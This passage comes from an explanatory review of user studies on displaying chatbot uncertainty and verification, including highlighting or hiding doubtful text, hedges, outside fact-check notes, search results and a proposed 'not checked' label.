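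Trust rose even though the text contained the same errors in every version. The question was about trust in the system, and people may reasonably trust a system more when it points out its own mistakes. But nobody asked the participants to find an error or decide whether to use the answer. The scores were also reliable by design, whereas a real verifier would sometimes color a true phrase red.

The researchers point out that people who first thought the answer was accurate trusted it less after seeing the scores, while the others trusted it more. They take this as a sign that the scores calibrate trust. Some of this change would have happened anyway, since people who start with an unusually high rating tend to give a more average one next time. The group that first thought the answer was accurate was also small, with only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second.

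Other results are less encouraging. Li and Aral found that highlighting lowered trust whether it marked high or low confidence. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

Coloring uncertain phrases can also leave a reader with too many places to look. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to mark whatever seemed uncertain in long answers. Some of the participants' doubts involved more than one phrase. One participant wondered how something observed in 1054 could have been first detected in 1968. Both dates could be right if the text meant a supernova and the pulsar it left behind, but coloring either date would not explain the apparent conflict.

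U-Lens groups doubtful content into a list of things to inspect, puts the most important first, and adds a reason for doubt and options for what to do next. In a comparison with ordinary confidence cues, 18 people who could do only a limited amount of checking worked more efficiently with U-Lens, directed their effort better and found the work less demanding. This comparison comes closer to measuring useful behavior than a trust rating does, but the sample is small.

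### Hiding doubtful passages

Some readers find it strange that a system would highlight its own mistakes instead of leaving them out. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) compared the two approaches. Its participants, 148 employees of one company, read short biographies written by ChatGPT, in which 43% of the facts were wrong on average. Some participants saw the doubtful parts highlighted in orange, and others saw the reliable parts highlighted in blue. A third version replaced the doubtful parts with "[..]", and a fourth made them vaguer, changing "moving to Paris in 1950" to "moving to another country in the 1950s".

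After reading each biography, participants judged whether a statement from the original version was correct. They could also open the person's Wikipedia page.

| Display | Statements judged correctly | Trust (1–5) | Opened Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 78% | 3.22 | 58% |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 | 37% |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 | 60% |
| Doubtful parts removed | 86% | 3.87 | 59% |
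| Doubtful parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 | 56% |

Removing the doubtful parts or making them vague worked clearly better than highlighting them. But with only about 30 people in each group, none of the four displays was clearly better or worse than plain text at helping people judge the statements.

People accepted more false statements with highlighting than with vague wording. This is surprising because the researchers had used human labels to decide what to highlight, so a participant who rejected every highlighted statement and accepted the rest would have been right every time. Some may have taken the orange for emphasis. Others may have relied on the highlights instead of checking, since fewer people opened Wikipedia with highlighting, though that difference could be chance.

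Hiding worked partly because of the same perfect labels. Everything left in the text was true, so participants only had to accept what they could still find there. A real verifier makes mistakes, and when falsehoods are rare, it may remove several true sentences for every false one. It will also leave in the false sentences it misses, with nothing around them to make readers suspicious.

Vague wording does less damage when the verifier is wrong. If a sentence says that a man moved to "another country" instead of naming the country, the reader loses some detail but still learns that he moved abroad. The vague wording can also be false, for example if he never left home. In the experiment, researchers corrected the vague sentences by hand. Do and Geyer suggest a compromise in which readers can reveal the hidden text by pointing at it, but they did not test it.

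### Hedged wording and outside evidence

A hedge states doubt in the answer itself and is meant to make the reader more careful. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied first-person hedges like the one in their title. According to Do and Geyer's summary, these hedges reduced overreliance and made people's judgments more accurate. This shows that people respond to hedges, but hedges can help with everyday answers only if they appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

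*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures error verifiability, which is how well a model's explanation helps a reader judge whether its answer is correct. A rater judges the answer first without the explanation and then with it. The paper sorts the cases into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater's first judgment was right, and averages the rater's final accuracy across the groups with equal weight.

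Suppose that, with the explanation, a rater correctly judges 40% of the wrong answers she had accepted without it, 80% of the wrong answers she had rejected, 70% of the right answers she had rejected and 90% of the right answers she had accepted. Her score is (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.9)/4 = 0.70. A rater who accepts every answer scores 0.5, even if 90% of the answers are right.

The researchers ranked answers by the model's confidence, using three different measures, and reworded the least confident ones to sound unsure. If low confidence reliably indicated errors, hedging only some of the answers should have worked best. In most tests, however, it was best to hedge all of them or none, and the gain was usually below 0.02. Hedging the least confident answers left out the wrong answers that the model had given with high confidence. Making the explanations simpler or better structured did not reliably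 help either.

Adding outside information did help. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged each claim in an explanation correct, incorrect or not verifiable, and the system added that model's objections to the explanation. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.625 to 0.711 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 0.636 to 0.705 on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Two other small models gained between 0.026 and 0.066. On mathematics, where the steps can be compared, showing where a solution disagreed with other attempts also helped.

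These raters were language models, so the result may not carry over to people. In the human part of the study, 19 students judged mathematics answers without any of the fact-checking notes. They were right 84% of the time when they saw only the answer and 81% when they also saw the explanation. The model raters may also have simply followed the notes, which worked because the model writing them was much stronger than the models it checked.

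The evidence that people benefit from outside information is better. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 US adults each rated the accuracy of nine chatbot answers, of which three were right, three slightly wrong and three badly wrong. One group saw three Google results beside each answer, another searched for themselves, and a third had no search results. Both search groups rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the third group did. Ratings of right answers stayed the same with ready-made results and rose when people searched for themselves.

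So users doubted the wrong answers without also doubting the right ones, a result few of the other displays have produced. The questions did not cover politics or obscure subjects, and the web has good pages about common misconceptions. Search results would help less with a new rumor, when most pages about it repeat the claim.

Pointing to a source does not always help users check an answer. When Do and colleagues added reference numbers to the Beyoncé answer or highlighted the matching parts of the Wikipedia passage, trust rose but people found the answer harder to check. The passage was already on the screen, so the marks added clutter and little information.

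### A visible "not checked" mark

A gray "not checked" mark is meant to counter the implied truth effect, in which readers take a missing label as a sign of accuracy. None of the experiments in this section compared such a mark with no label. Zhu and colleagues included a "not verifiable" verdict but did not measure its effect separately.

Uncertainty labels would need careful wording, since ChatGPT's "unsure" answers raised belief in false headlines in the headline experiment by DeVerna and colleagues. "Not checked" should also look different from "checked, not enough evidence", because the second means that somebody has already searched. If a database outage prevents a check, the label should be "not checked". Both labels would lose their effect if they appeared on nearly every sentence, so a single notice at the top might work better for a verifier that covers very little.

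### An example label

The ambulance example shows what a fuller label could look like. Suppose a chatbot correctly answers that an ambulance ride in Japan is free. The label might be:

> This claim is supported by one source, a government web page (open the passage). The check, made on February 15, 2026, covered whether the ambulance ride is free, but not what the hospital charges. People rechecked 200 recent "supported" verdicts on similar questions and found 6 wrong.

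(The web page and the counts are invented.) The second line keeps the verdict from spreading to hospital fees.

The last line gives readers the figure they need, the share of "supported" verdicts that are wrong, rather than the false acceptance rate. That share depends on the base rate of false claims, so a count from one kind of question could mislead readers if applied to another. Giving a count also avoids the word "confidence", which people understand in different ways.

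Researchers have tested some parts of this label separately:

| Part | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Tang and colleagues; Warren and colleagues | Verdicts and confidence marks changed beliefs, and confidence marks did so for right and wrong answers alike |
| What was checked | Zhu and colleagues | Notes on individual claims helped language models judge answers; no test with people |
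| Source | Nahar and colleagues | Search results lowered belief in wrong answers and not in right ones |
| Date | None of these studies | Unknown |
| How often such verdicts are wrong | Amaddio and colleagues | Prior beliefs mattered less when the stated accuracy was 97% than when it was 67% |

The parts of the label may work less well together than separately. Five lines under every sentence would be unreadable, so most of the label would have to stay hidden until the reader clicks. Warren and colleagues' interviewees liked drop-down panels with short excerpts from the source, but one admitted that she would skip the sources when in a rush. The verdict and the error count should probably stay visible, because readers who never click need those most.

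A proper test would attach the label to both right and wrong verdicts and count how many of each people accept. Errors should also be about as rare in the test as they are in actual use. Two-thirds of the answers in the search experiment were wrong, as were 43% of the facts in the biographies, and participants who see errors that often may become more careful than ordinary readers. At an error rate of 3%, someone who reads 30 labels will see about one wrong verdict, so 1,000 participants would provide roughly 900 judgments of wrong verdicts.
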